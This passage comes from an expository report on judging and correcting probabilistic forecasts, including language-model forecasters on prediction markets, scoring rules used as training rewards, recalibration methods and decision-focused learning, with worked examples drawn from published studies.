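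The cost gaps that Raeth and Ludwig report are harder to interpret than the incurred costs. They take the absolute difference between expected and incurred cost in every case before averaging, so errors in opposite directions do not cancel, and even a perfect forecast has a gap. Suppose the true risk of frost is 5% and a lost crop costs 10. A grower who leaves the crop unprotected expects to lose 0.5 and loses either 0 or 10, for an average gap of 0.95. A grower who wrongly put the risk at zero would have an average gap of only 0.5. Like absolute error, and unlike incurred cost, the gap can favor overconfident forecasts, and Arches's temperature ensembles were the more overconfident of the two.

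### Language models on prediction markets

Prophet Arena, the benchmark behind *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, ranks language models by Brier score, calibration and betting return. Its first large evaluation covered 1,367 events from Kalshi, a US prediction market, that ended before October 11, 2025. About three quarters of the events were in sports. The evaluation compared 23 entrants, some of them the same model with different reasoning settings. All received the same news and market prices.

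To calculate a return, the researchers had each model bet $1 on every market. A contract pays $1 if its side wins, and the model bought Yes or No, whichever had the higher expected payout for the price. An average return of 1 means breaking even. The results for five representative models were:

| | Brier score (95% interval) | Expected calibration error | Average return (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
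| GPT-5 | 0.184 ± 0.006 | 0.042 | 0.943 ± 0.042 |
| Grok-4 | 0.189 ± 0.005 | 0.043 | 0.864 ± 0.052 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.194 ± 0.006 | 0.041 | 0.909 ± 0.101 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.197 ± 0.007 | 0.067 | 0.883 ± 0.053 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 0.219 ± 0.008 | 0.060 | 0.805 ± 0.040 |
| Market prices | 0.187 ± 0.006 | 0.069 | 0.899 ± 0.043 |

Grok-4 is second of the five models by Brier score and fourth by return, while Claude Sonnet 4 has the best calibration. Most of these differences could be due to chance. The intervals for Grok-4's and Claude's returns overlap almost completely, and only Llama-4-Scout is clearly behind GPT-5 on both Brier score and return. Intervals for paired differences would be a better test, but the published comparison omits them.

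None of the five models broke even. Fees explain some of the shortfall, since a bettor who used the market's probabilities got back only 0.899 per unit staked. Returns are also very sensitive to single events. The University of Chicago's *Breaking New Ground in Machine Learning and AI* describes a bet by o3-mini, which gave Toronto's football club a 30% chance of winning when the market price implied 11%. Toronto won, and the bet paid about nine times the stake. In a test of 100 bets, one such win adds about 0.09 to the average return, which is more than the difference between GPT-5 and Grok-4. By comparison, a single event can change an average Brier score over 100 questions by at most 0.01.

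Betting return also measures something different from accuracy, because it depends on the price. Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026), in *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, derive the connection. Suppose a bettor with forecast p faces a price q and buys 2(p − q) Yes contracts, or sells them if the number is negative. Before trading costs, the profit is

profit = (market's Brier score − forecaster's Brier score) + (p − q)².

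If the true probability is 60%, the price is 50% and the forecast is 90%, the forecaster's expected Brier score is 0.33 and the market's is 0.25. The bettor still expects a profit of −0.08 + 0.16 = 0.08, because the forecast, though too high, is on the same side of the price as the true probability.

A forecaster can also have a better average score than the market and still lose money by staking the same amount on every question, as Prophet Arena's rule does. This can happen when the forecaster is far more accurate than the market on one question but slightly on the wrong side of the price on nine others. When Gu and colleagues replayed thousands of AI forecasts, better accuracy reliably led to profit only if stakes grew with the disagreement between forecast and price, as in the formula. *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) reports a related result from a modest sample, in which better rules for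 choosing and sizing bets improved returns although the forecasts stayed the same.

### Newer models

In *Prediction Arena*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave six newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi from January 12 to March 9, 2026. Each model lost between 16.0% and 30.8% of its money. The average loss was 22.6% on Kalshi but only 1.1% on Polymarket, where the models started trading on February 9 and could search for markets themselves. This difference is so large that it is hard to treat either figure as a measure of forecasting ability.

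A trading strategy can also make money on one type of question and lose money on another. For the 2024 US elections, *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) calculates that a trader who believed Polymarket's prices would have made 73 cents per dollar against Kalshi on the national presidential race, though this figure rests on a single election. The same strategy would have lost money on races for governor.

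AI forecasters have improved a great deal since the Prophet Arena evaluation. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that they now equal or beat the best humans on traditional forecasting questions. In a summer 2026 contest on the forecasting site Metaculus, ten professional forecasters beat the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a difference at least that large would arise by chance 93.5% of the time if the two groups were equally good. Neither result includes a betting return.

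A user who can already see a market price needs to know what a model adds to it. Vaticinus Research's *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026) examines this on 25 rounds of the ForecastBench benchmark, from July 2024 to May 2026. Combining a model's forecast with the price improved the log score by only about 0.001 on average, with no upward trend. Expert human forecasts improved it by about 0.09, though only one round had human data. If this is right, a good Brier score on market questions may mostly reflect the price, which would help to explain the trading losses. Vaticinus, which develops forecasting systems, found slightly larger improvements from systems that do their own research.

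### Proper scores as training rewards

Developers can also use a score to train a forecaster. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, August 2026) compared five strictly proper scores as rewards for training the same language model, GPT-OSS-120B, on 7,076 questions about news events and tested the results on another 965. The model produced eight forecasts for each training question. Training then made the forecasts that scored above the average of the eight more likely and the others less likely.

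Two of the rewards take their weights from beta distributions. One gives most weight to low thresholds, and the other to thresholds near 50%.

| Training reward | Brier score | Log score | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.165 | 0.513 | 0.043 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.519 | 0.057 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.527 | 0.054 |
| Beta, low thresholds | 0.168 | 0.522 | 0.045 |
| Beta, near 50% | 0.173 | 0.554 | 0.095 |
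| None (original model) | 0.186 | 0.559 | 0.110 |

Lower is better in every column. All five rewards improved the original model's Brier score, but the differences between the leading ones are unreliable. The Brier-trained model had the best Brier score by 0.0005, but when Turtel and colleagues repeated the log and Brier training three times each, the log-trained models had the better average, 0.1651 against 0.1662.

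The models differed more consistently in the type of error they made. Turtel and colleagues used a statistical model to separate systematic bias, useful information and random noise. Across the repeated runs, the Brier-trained models used more information, while the log-trained ones had less bias and noise. Someone who averages many forecasts can remove much of the noise and so might prefer the Brier-trained model, while someone who acts on a single forecast might prefer the log-trained one.

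The reward concentrated near 50% produced the worst of the five trained models, even by its own score, under all three ways of pooling the forecasts. Training directly on the score a user cares about therefore does not guarantee the best result on that score. This is probably because proper scores share the same best forecast but weight errors differently. This reward gives less than half a percent of its weight to thresholds below 20%, so a forecast of 5% earns almost the same reward as one of 20%. Only 27% of the training events happened, so many good forecasts are low, and the reward did little to train the model to get them right. Turtel and colleagues trained this version only once and did not tune the settings for each reward, so it might do better in another run or with other settings.

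### The optimizer's curse

The best measured value among several candidates tends to overstate that candidate's true value, even if each measurement is unbiased. Luck in the sample helps a candidate come first, so the winner has usually had some. *Valuing Winners* (2026) credits Smith and Winkler (2006) with introducing this effect as the *optimizer's curse*.

If ten new predictors are all exactly as good as the current one, and their measured savings have independent errors, each with a standard error of 66, the largest measured saving will average about 100, although no real saving exists. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) explains that the average of a minimum can never be higher than the minimum of the averages, so the lowest measured cost is, on average, no higher than the lowest true cost, and usually lower.

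The bias can be large in practice. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) examined 55 papers published in *Management Science* over a decade. All but two used the same estimated model to choose actions and to estimate their benefit. In tests where the true benefit was zero, this method produced estimated gains of around 60%, within the 22–75% range reported in published studies. Planners that search through a learned model risk the same bias.

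The simplest remedy is to test the winner again on fresh cases and to use only those cases to estimate its value. If there are too few cases for that, the user can shrink each estimate toward the average candidate:

estimated true advantage = measured advantage × τ²/(τ² + σ²),

where τ is the standard deviation of the true differences between candidates and σ is the standard error of each measurement. (The formula assumes that both follow normal distributions.) If τ and σ are equal, half of the measured advantage is probably luck. Shrinking leaves the ranking alone if every candidate has the same standard error. Otherwise it can change the choice, because a candidate with only a few test cases loses more of its apparent lead.

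Success stories need the same caution, since people who lost money rarely tell theirs. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) recounts meeting one founder whose AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months and another who said his company was beating the stock market by 25%. Alexander notes that the second result could be luck. Luck is an unlikely explanation for the first if the account is accurate and the founder added no money, because at fair odds the chance of multiplying a stake about 57,000 times is at most 1 in 57,000.

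### When a general score is more reliable

A user's own losses from errors are the right standard in principle, but a small sample may measure them so poorly that a general score is a better guide. Suppose an event happens in half of all cases. A calibrated predictor gives it a probability of 20% in 45 cases out of 100, 70% in another 45 and 95% in the remaining 10. A second predictor always gives 50%. The user loses 9 from a false alarm and 1 from a miss, so she should act only when the probability is above 90%. The first predictor is better for her because it identifies the few cases in which she should act.

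In a test of 100 cases, the two predictors lead to different actions in only 10. There is a 60% chance that the event happens in all 10, in which case the calibrated predictor saves her 10. There is a 31% chance of exactly one false alarm, which cancels the saving, and a 9% chance of two or more, which makes the worse predictor look cheaper. Comparing Brier scores would almost never make the worse predictor look better, because the calibrated predictor's expected score is 0.171 against the other's 0.25, a difference of nearly four standard errors.

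Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, give a formula that explains the contrast. If two predictors give probabilities p and r for an event with true probability q, the difference between their Brier scores has a variance of

4q(1 − q)(p − r)².

Every disagreement therefore provides some evidence, whereas the user's cost changes only when p and r lie on opposite sides of her threshold. Even so, small differences take many questions to detect. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate that, with outcomes near 50% and forecasts that typically differ by 15 percentage points, detecting a true difference of 0.02 takes about 350 questions, and 0.01 takes about four times as many.

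Specialized measures can be unstable, as in the ForecastBench data. Vaticinus Research split the questions in each round into random halves and ranked the models on each half. The average correlation between the two rankings was 0.87 for Brier scores, but only 0.22 for a coefficient meant to capture what a model adds to the market price. The more repeatable Brier ranking can still be the wrong one to use, because a model can earn a good Brier score by copying the price.

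A general score is therefore the safer choice when the user's costs depend on a few cases and she has good reason to think that the predictor with more information overall also has more near her threshold. It is the wrong choice for A and B, whose cost curves cross. At a threshold of 10%, more data would only make a user of the Brier score more confident in A, the predictor with the higher cost. A bounded score is a useful compromise. It averages over a range of thresholds around the user's own, so it draws on more of the disagreements between the candidates than a score at her threshold alone, but leaves out those that could never affect her decision.

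## Correcting the predictor or changing how it is used

At a threshold of 10%, B is much better than A. But a client with a threshold of 35% would do better to ignore B, because it forecasts 40% for cases in which the event happens only 24% of the time. Someone who finds such a fault in a useful predictor can either correct the forecasts or act on them differently. The choice depends mostly on how many past outcomes are on record and on what the user can say about her decision.

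### When a miscalibrated model is worse than none

Much of the evidence on the harm from miscalibration comes from medicine. In *Calibration of Risk Prediction Models*, Van Calster and Vickers (2015) studied how miscalibration affects net benefit. For each test, they simulated 500,000 patients with correct risk estimates and then distorted the estimates. They compared the result with two policies that need no model, treating everyone and treating no one.

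| Distortion | Where the model could be worse than a fixed policy |
|---|---|
| All risks too high | Above the base rate, worse than treating no one |
| All risks too low | Below the base rate, worse than treating everyone |
| Risks too extreme (low ones too low, high ones too high) | Both of the above |
| Risks too close to the base rate | Nowhere |

Miscalibration always reduced net benefit, but reduced it less when the model separated patients well or the threshold was near the base rate. B fits this pattern because it overestimates risk and the client it harms has a threshold far above the base rate.

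Forecasts that are too close to the base rate are safer. If such a forecast reaches a threshold well above the base rate, the true risk is even higher, so the user is right to act. The user's only mistakes are failures to act, and someone who never acts would make them too.

Real models show the same pattern. A version of the Framingham score, an estimate of the 10-year risk of cardiovascular disease, overestimated the risk for patients in UK general practice. Only 6.6% of the women and 8.7% of the men developed the disease, and using the score did more harm than good at risk thresholds of about 20% and above. *A Calibration Hierarchy for Risk Models* (Van Calster, Nieboer and Steyerberg, 2015) argues, with a mathematical proof, that a calibrated model cannot do this kind of harm.

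Van Calster and Vickers also give an example in which recalibration repaired the damage. After chemotherapy for testicular cancer that has spread, surgeons often remove lymph nodes in case they still contain tumor. If the tissue is benign, the operation brings no benefit. A model estimated the probability that the tissue was benign. It was built on 150 Norwegian patients, 52% of whom had only benign tissue. Among 315 patients in Indiana, 27% had only benign tissue, and the model's forecasts were too extreme. The model was worse than a fixed policy at thresholds up to 15% and between 65% and 90%. The upper range probably matters more, since a doctor would want to be fairly sure that the tissue was benign before leaving it in place.

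After recalibration, the model was no longer worse than either fixed policy. But Van Calster and Vickers fitted and tested the correction on the same patients, so the correction might work less well on new patients.

### Recalibrating B

Exact recalibration changes B's 2% to 0.67% and its 40% to 24%. Its Brier score falls from 0.087 to 0.077, which is better than A's 0.080. If a false alarm costs t and a miss costs 1 − t, the losses per 1,000 cases are:

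| Threshold | 1% | 10% | 20% | 25% | 35% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 50 | 60 | 65 | 65 | 50 |
| B, original | 9 | 34 | 64 | 79 | 109 | 50 |
| B, recalibrated | 7 | 34 | 64 | 75 | 65 | 50 |

The correction changes decisions only for users whose thresholds lie between one of B's original forecasts and the true frequency, and it helps those users. Those with thresholds between 24% and 40% stop acting on the upper group, which removes the extra losses from B's miscalibration. Those with thresholds between 0.67% and 2% stop acting on the lower group.

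A is still better between 18% and 30%, even though recalibrated B has the better Brier score, because recalibration cannot pick out the riskiest cases within B's upper group.

Exact recalibration cannot hurt people who best respond to forecasts, because the best response to a calibrated forecast is the best action available for the group of cases that receive it. This argument does not cover people who respond in other ways.

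The most any user can gain from the correction is the calibration decision loss, which is 0.128 for B. This loss is at most twice the expected calibration error, so users gain little from recalibrating a predictor whose calibration error is already small.

### How recalibration can make things worse

In practice, an analyst has to estimate the true frequencies from a record of past cases. Suppose the record contains 100 cases, and B forecast 40% in 40 of them, when the true frequency for such cases is 24%. There is a 22% chance that the event happened in 7 or fewer of the 40, which would make the recalibrated forecast 17.5% or lower. A client with a threshold of 20% would then stop protecting these cases, whereas the original 40%, though badly wrong, would have correctly led her to protect them. If protection costs 2 and an unprotected event costs 10, her total per 1,000 cases rises from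 840 to 1,000.

The same small record would probably help the client with a 35% threshold, because there is a 92% chance that the estimate falls below 35% and corrects her mistake. The amount of data needed for recalibration therefore depends on how close the user's threshold is to the true frequency. *Calibration* (2019), a paper on medical prediction, warns that testing a model's calibration in a new setting requires a sufficiently large sample.

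Many methods give similar forecasts the same value to reduce noise, which can discard information. If an analyst puts all of A's forecasts into one bin, its 5% and 30% both become 10%. A is still perfectly calibrated, but a client with a 20% threshold no longer protects anyone, and her cost rises from 800 to 1,000.

A correction can also go out of date. Suppose conditions change, and the event now happens in 40% of the cases where B predicts 40%. A client with a 35% threshold who still reads B's 40% as 24% will not protect any of those cases.

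Feng and colleagues tested six common recalibration methods on the language models' forecasts of rain and Bitcoin prices, across 40 combinations of model and question. They used 45% of the cases to fit each correction and the rest to test it. For each combination, they calculated the informativeness gap of the original forecasts over the corrected ones, which is the most any user could lose by switching to the corrected ones.

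*Temperature scaling* did worst. Some user could lose more than 0.05 in nearly half of the combinations. It multiplies the log odds of every forecast, ln(p/(1 − p)), by the same number, which makes the forecasts all more extreme or all less extreme. With *histogram binning*, which replaces each forecast with the observed frequency in its bin, some user could lose more than 0.05 in about 30% of the combinations. The most reliable method was *scaling-binning*, which fits a smooth curve and then bins the results. The other three methods came in between.

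Temperature scaling can make B's forecasts worse for some users. B gets its best log score when its log odds are multiplied by about 1.8, which turns 40% into 32% and 2% into 0.09%. Expected calibration error falls by about half, from 0.072 to 0.037. But the true frequency among the cases originally forecast at 2% is 0.67%, so a user with a threshold of 0.5% now wrongly leaves 600 cases unprotected. One multiplier cannot correct both forecasts, but *Platt scaling*, another of the six methods, also adds a constant to the log odds, so with enough data it could correct both exactly.

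Some of the harm that Feng and colleagues measured is probably noise, since they had only about 11 events to fit a correction for the rarest Bitcoin price rises. But anyone who recalibrates from a short record has the same problem.

Feng and colleagues also tried adding decision value to the fitting itself. Their version chooses the correction that minimizes

α × (log score) + (1 − α) × (gap of the exactly recalibrated predictor over the corrected one),

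where α is between 0 and 1. This reduced the harm clearly for temperature scaling and less for Platt scaling and scaling-binning. They let α differ from one question to the next, which gave the new version more freedom than the standard one.

### Moving the threshold

A user without past outcomes can't recalibrate a predictor, but may still be able to estimate how miscalibrated it could be. In *Decision-Making under Miscalibration*, Rothblum and Yona (2022) work out which decision threshold the user should apply to the forecasts, given that estimate. Their rule minimizes worst-case regret, which is the most the user could lose compared with the best threshold in hindsight. The worst case covers every predictor and population with no more than the estimated miscalibration.

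Suppose the true frequency could be up to 10 percentage points above or below each forecast, and the user's threshold is 7%. If the forecast is 5%, the true frequency is between 0 and 15%. Acting loses at most 0.07 per case compared with not acting, if the frequency is zero. Not acting loses at most 0.15 − 0.07 = 0.08 compared with acting, if the frequency is 15%. To minimize her worst-case loss, the user should therefore act, even though the forecast is below 7%. At a forecast of 4%, both worst-case losses are 0.07, so 4% is the best threshold to use.

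For a threshold t and a largest possible error α, the rule is:

| User's threshold t | What to do | Example with α = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Up to α/2 | Always act | 5% or less: always act |
| α/2 to α | Use 2t − α | 7% becomes 4% |
| α to 1 − α | Use t | 10% to 90%: no change |
| 1 − α to 1 − α/2 | Use 2t − (1 − α) | 93% becomes 96% |
| Above 1 − α/2 | Never act | Above 95%: never act |

The threshold moves only near the ends of the scale because a probability cannot go below 0 or above 1. If the threshold and the forecast are both 20%, the true frequency could be anywhere from 10% to 30%, and the worst case is a loss of 0.10 whether she acts or not. The possibility of error is therefore no reason to lower a threshold of 20%, which already accounts for a miss being four times as bad as a false alarm.

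If the user knows only the expected calibration error, α, the rule is more cautious, because the error could be concentrated in the forecasts that matter to her. If her original threshold t is below α, she should change it to 1 + α − α/t, or to the lowest possible threshold if this value is negative. With an expected error of 10%, someone whose t is 9% or less should act in practically every case.

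This caution can increase losses. B's largest error is 16 percentage points, so a client with a 5% threshold who follows the rule protects everyone. She loses 45 per 1,000 cases, compared with 19 if she had trusted B. The rule doesn't help the client with a 35% threshold, because it leaves her threshold unchanged. It doesn't use the direction of B's errors, which recalibration would have revealed.

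Rothblum and Yona tested their approach on data from 2,159 patients with traumatic brain injury, 23% of whom died within six months. When they trained a risk model on few patients, moving the threshold improved net benefit. With more training data, assuming a large error made the results considerably worse.

Rothblum and Yona also examined patients who had been short of oxygen before or at admission, which was not among the model's inputs. For this group, using the model was worse than a fixed policy at some thresholds. The rule removed this harm when they assumed an expected error of 20%. But at that setting, the rule makes almost no use of the model for thresholds below about 17% or above about 83%, so much of the protection may have come from not using the model.

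### Acting on partly calibrated forecasts

Some predictors are not fully calibrated but are known to be right on average in certain groups of cases. This partial guarantee matters most for forecasts with many possible outcomes, because the data needed for full calibration grows exponentially with the number of outcomes. *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues, 2026) derives how a cautious user should act on forecasts that have only this partial guarantee.

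Let f be the forecast and q(f) the true frequency when the forecast is f. A set of tests describes what the user knows about q. Each test is a function h, and the predictor passes if the average of h(f) × (q(f) − f) is zero. The user looks for the rule a that solves

max over a, min over q, of the average of u(a(f), q(f)),

where u is the expected payoff and q can be anything that passes the tests. If the predictor passes every possible test, it is fully calibrated and she should best respond to the forecast. If there are no tests, she should ignore the forecast and pick the action with the best worst case.

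Between these extremes, Kiyani and colleagues prove, she should best respond to a worst-case frequency instead of the forecast. With k tests, this is the p between 0 and 1 that minimizes

V(p) + p × [λ₁h₁(f) + … + λₖhₖ(f)],

where V(p) is the payoff of the best action at probability p. The λs are weights that a computer can find efficiently. The theorem assumes that the user cares only about her expected payoff.

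If a predictor is right on average within each of several bins, the worst-case frequency for each bin is the bin's average. Someone who knew only that A was right on average over all cases should therefore treat predictions of 5% and 30% both as 10%. With a threshold of 20%, she would protect no one, which would cost her 1,000, whereas trusting A would have cost her 800.

A decision maker can trust the forecasts themselves under a much weaker condition than full calibration. It is enough for the average forecast to equal the average outcome among the cases where each action is the best response. This is a slightly stronger form of the decision calibration described in the previous section. With two actions, checking it takes only two comparisons.

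Expected payoffs are linear in the probability, so if these averages match, the best response earns the same average payoff under every q that passes the tests. One such q equals the forecasts, and under it no other rule earns more than the best response. Therefore, no other rule has a better worst case.

If the averages match only approximately, the guarantee weakens gradually. For example, suppose there are two actions, and each action's payoff differs by at most 1 between the outcomes. If the mismatch for each action, weighted by its share of cases, is at most 0.01, the best response's worst case is at most 0.02 below that of any other rule.

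The theorem guarantees the best worst-case result, which may not be the best result the user could get. Suppose forecasts of 20% and 40% are equally common, the event happens in 30% of all cases, and the user acts when the probability is above 10%. She acts on both forecasts, and the average forecast matches the overall frequency of the event. The true frequencies could still be 5% and 55%, in which case she should act only on the 40% forecasts. But she can't tell this from the averages alone, and if the forecasts were right, ignoring the 20% forecasts would leave her worse off.

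Kiyani and colleagues tested the robust rule on two decisions with three options each: how much staff and capacity to provide for a bike-sharing service, and how much to invest in housing. In both, a neural network trained on squared error made the forecasts. This training makes the average of forecast × error roughly zero, which gives the user one test without extra work. Kiyani and colleagues evaluated the rules on ordinary test data and on outcomes they constructed to pass that test while being as bad as possible for one of the rules.

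| Average payoff (higher is better) | Ordinary data | Worst case for robust rule | Worst case for best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bikes: best response | 0.474 | 0.402 | 0.393 |
| Bikes: robust rule | 0.463 | 0.410 | 0.412 |
| Housing: best response | 0.216 | 0.160 | 0.155 |
| Housing: robust rule | 0.207 | 0.164 | 0.166 |

Compared with the best response, the robust rule's payoff is 0.011 lower on the ordinary bike data and 0.019 higher in the best response's worst case. If those were the only two possibilities, the robust rule would have a higher average payoff only if the worst case had a probability above about 37%. For housing, the threshold is 45%. These are high probabilities for outcomes constructed to be as damaging as possible, so the robust rule suits someone who has to guarantee a minimum payoff better than someone who wants a good average.

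### Which remedy to use

| What is available | Remedy | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Many past outcomes from current conditions | Recalibrate, without merging forecasts that lead to different actions | The correction goes out of date |
| Few past outcomes, but a known threshold | Compare the average forecast and outcome on each side of the threshold, and trust the forecasts if they match | A match or mismatch by chance |
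| Known payoffs, and forecasts that are right on average within bins | Best respond to the bin average | A lower payoff if the forecasts were right all along |
| No past outcomes, but a known threshold and a believable limit on the error | Use Rothblum and Yona's threshold | Acting on everyone, or no one, without need |
| A predictor that groups together cases the user needs to tell apart | Find another predictor, or combine the two | Too few cases to learn what each combination means |

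## When a miscalibrated prediction leads to a better action

At a threshold of 10%, B is more useful than A despite its errors. A stronger claim is that a distortion can itself improve decisions, so that a predictor leads to better actions than its corrected version would.

Miscalibration cannot help someone who has only the forecast and takes the action that would be best if it were correct, since exact recalibration never makes that person worse off. A distortion can help only if people misread probabilities, have information the predictor lacks, depend on a model too simple to fit the truth, or follow a rule they cannot change. Even then, a different threshold, display or rule might bring the same gain without distorting the probability.

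### People who misread probabilities

Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, tested whether overconfident advice would improve people's answers. Participants dated paintings, recognized cities from photos, looked for sarcasm in online comments or guessed people's income level. Each task had 32 questions with two possible answers. Participants answered, saw the advice and its confidence, and could then revise their answers. The "AI" advice was the average answer of earlier participants, and its confidence was roughly calibrated, with an expected calibration error of 0.074.

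In a first round with 49 to 79 people per task, participants changed their response only about half the time. On the painting task, they were right 64% of the time alone and 76% after advice, while the advice was right 90% of the time. Most participants would have done better if they had followed the advice more often.

The researchers fitted a model of when people revise their answers and by how much, and used it to choose how to distort the advice. If the advice has log odds A, the distorted version has log odds of the same sign and size α|A| + β. It always favors the same answer as the original, but weak advice looks stronger. When β is 1, for example, all advice appears with at least 73% confidence.

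They then recruited 50 new people in the United States for each task and gave each person either the original or the distorted advice. Accuracy rose more with the distorted advice in nearly all the tasks. In a repeat with British participants, the distortion raised final accuracy by 8.5 percentage points for paintings and 1.7 for cities, or 5.2 overall. The gain across both countries is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.009), but the size of the gain is uncertain because each version of each task had only about 25 people.

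A later experiment found the opposite. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, had 126 people identify US cities from photos with an AI that was right 70% of the time. Depending on the group, its average stated confidence was 60% (underconfident), 70% (calibrated) or 80% (overconfident). The calibrated AI raised people's accuracy by 11.9 percentage points, the overconfident one by 7.2 and the underconfident one by 6.5. People accepted 41% of the overconfident AI's wrong advice, compared with 28% of the calibrated AI's.

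The two results may differ because the advice was much better than the people in one study and only slightly better in the other. If errors were independent, the advice would be right in 84% of disagreements about a painting, so almost anything that made people follow it would help. In the study by Li and colleagues, unaided people were right 65% of the time. Under the same assumption, when only one of the two was right, it would be the AI in just 56% of cases. People there needed to know which advice to accept, and inflated confidence made that harder.

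People may also misjudge probabilities in a regular way. Prospect theory, a psychological account of choice under risk, holds that they give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little. One standard formula for the weight is

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ).

Prospect theory's weighting function, with γ = 0.71 as estimated for US respondents, implies that people treat a 5% chance like 11% and a 90% chance like 79%. In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) distorted calibrated forecasts to offset this effect. In one experiment, 150 people rated how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity, and in another, 175 people played loan officers. Calibration alone barely changed how closely people's decisions followed the forecasts. Adding the distortion made decisions follow the forecasts more closely, although people did not report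 more trust. The study did not compare payoffs, so it does not establish that the decisions were better.

The formula shows how such a distortion could improve a decision. Suppose A's client, whose threshold is 10%, weighs probabilities this way. She treats A's 5% forecasts like 11%, so she protects all 1,000 cases and pays 1,000 instead of 600. If A displayed 1.6% instead of 5%, she would treat it like 5% and make the right choice.

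An honest display could do the same. A could show 5% with the note "below your threshold of 10%: do not protect", and she would pay 600 if she followed it. Vodrahalli and colleagues told participants that the advice was about 80% accurate, but for paintings it was right 90% of the time. Telling them the correct figure might have produced some of the gain that came from the distortion, but the experiment did not compare the two.

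### Users with information of their own

A calibrated forecast can also fail a user who combines it with her own judgment. In an invented example, a calibrated predictor gives each of 200 patients a 30% or 60% chance of having a disease. Before seeing the forecast, a doctor judges each patient's risk to be low or high.

| Forecast | Doctor's view | Patients | With the disease | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
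| 30% | Low | 80 | 14 | 17.5% |
| 30% | High | 20 | 16 | 80% |
| 60% | Low | 40 | 21 | 52.5% |
| 60% | High | 60 | 39 | 65% |

A doctor who is worried despite a low forecast has usually noticed information that the predictor didn't have. If the forecast is high too, she may only be reacting to the same test results that the predictor used.

Suppose a needless treatment carries a loss of 7 and a missed case a loss of 3, so her threshold is 70%. She should treat only the 20 patients in the second row, for a total loss of 250. But this means treating a worrying patient with a 30% forecast and not an equally worrying one with a 60% forecast, which seems perverse. If she uses only rules under which a higher forecast or a stronger suspicion never counts against treatment, her best option is to treat nobody, for a total loss of 270.

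Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, prove that there are infinitely many such cases. They call a predictor *aligned* with its user if the event never becomes less frequent as either one's confidence rises. With perfect alignment, some natural rule is optimal. If the frequency falls by at most α as confidence rises, the best natural rule loses at most α × (m + 1.5f) per case compared with the optimal rule, where m is the loss from a miss and f the loss from a false alarm.

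The proposed remedy is a stricter form of calibration called *multicalibration*, in which forecasts are calibrated within each of several groups. Here the groups are the levels of the user's own confidence. The doctor would then see the frequencies in the last column of the table, and using her ordinary 70% threshold would reduce her loss to 250. The system has to collect her opinion before it gives a forecast, and it needs enough past cases at each level of her confidence.

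*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) reports a follow-up experiment in which people guessed the color of a card drawn from a pile of 65 after seeing 21 of the cards. Three groups had the same perfectly calibrated AI, but the researchers varied how well people's confidence aligned with the AI's by controlling which cards people saw. When people's first guess was wrong, they were at least 15 percentage points more likely to end with the best guess in the two better-aligned groups than in the worst-aligned one.

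However, the three groups also saw differently biased samples of cards. A fourth group allows a cleaner comparison because it saw the same kind of sample as the worst-aligned group, but with forecasts that the researchers had recalibrated to people's own confidence. It did only about 2 percentage points better than the worst-aligned group, and the evidence was strong only for people whose first guess was right. Recalibration reduced the misalignment but did not remove it, so a larger record might produce a larger gain.

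Alignment also makes advice easier to learn from. With 4 levels of her own confidence and 100 of the AI's, a user without alignment may have to learn what to do in 400 separate situations. With perfect alignment, she needs to learn only 4 thresholds, one for each level of her own confidence. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) proves that without alignment, worst-case total regret over T decisions grows at least in proportion to √(H × B × T), where H is the number of human confidence levels and B the number of AI confidence levels. Under perfect alignment, a simple learning method keeps total regret to the order of √(H × T × log T), however many levels the AI uses.

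### Models that cannot fit the truth

The previous section's remedies assume that someone can correct the forecasts. Sometimes the model is too simple for that. Suppose a driver chooses between a side road that always takes 25 minutes and a highway whose time depends on traffic, and has to predict the highway time with a straight line:

| Traffic level | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
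| True highway time (minutes) | 10 | 10 | 12 | 18 | 50 |
| Line with the smallest squared error | 2.4 | 11.2 | 20 | 28.8 | 37.6 |
| The same line, lowered by 6 | −3.6 | 5.2 | 14 | 22.8 | 31.6 |

A driver who follows the best-fitting line takes the side road at traffic level 3 and wastes 7 minutes. The lowered line leads to the right choice at every level, even though its mean squared error is higher (115 versus 79) and it predicts a negative travel time on an empty road.

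*Decision-focused learning* trains a model to lead to good choices of this kind. Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017), in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, define a loss for this purpose, the *SPO loss*:

SPO loss = true cost of the action that the prediction leads to − true cost of the best action.

The best-fitting line has an average SPO loss of 1.4 minutes, and the lowered line has none. Elmachtoub and Grigas give a similar example, in which lines that look nothing like the data choose the faster of two routes every time. They describe such predictions as "tricking" the optimizer into good decisions. When the predictions are travel times for whole routes, doubling them all doesn't change the SPO loss, so they need not be close to the actual travel times.

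The SPO loss is hard to train on because it stays constant until the choice changes, then jumps. Elmachtoub and Grigas therefore train on a smoother loss that is never below it. In their simulations of route planning, a linear model trained this way beat a random forest, a much more flexible model, when the true relationship was highly nonlinear.

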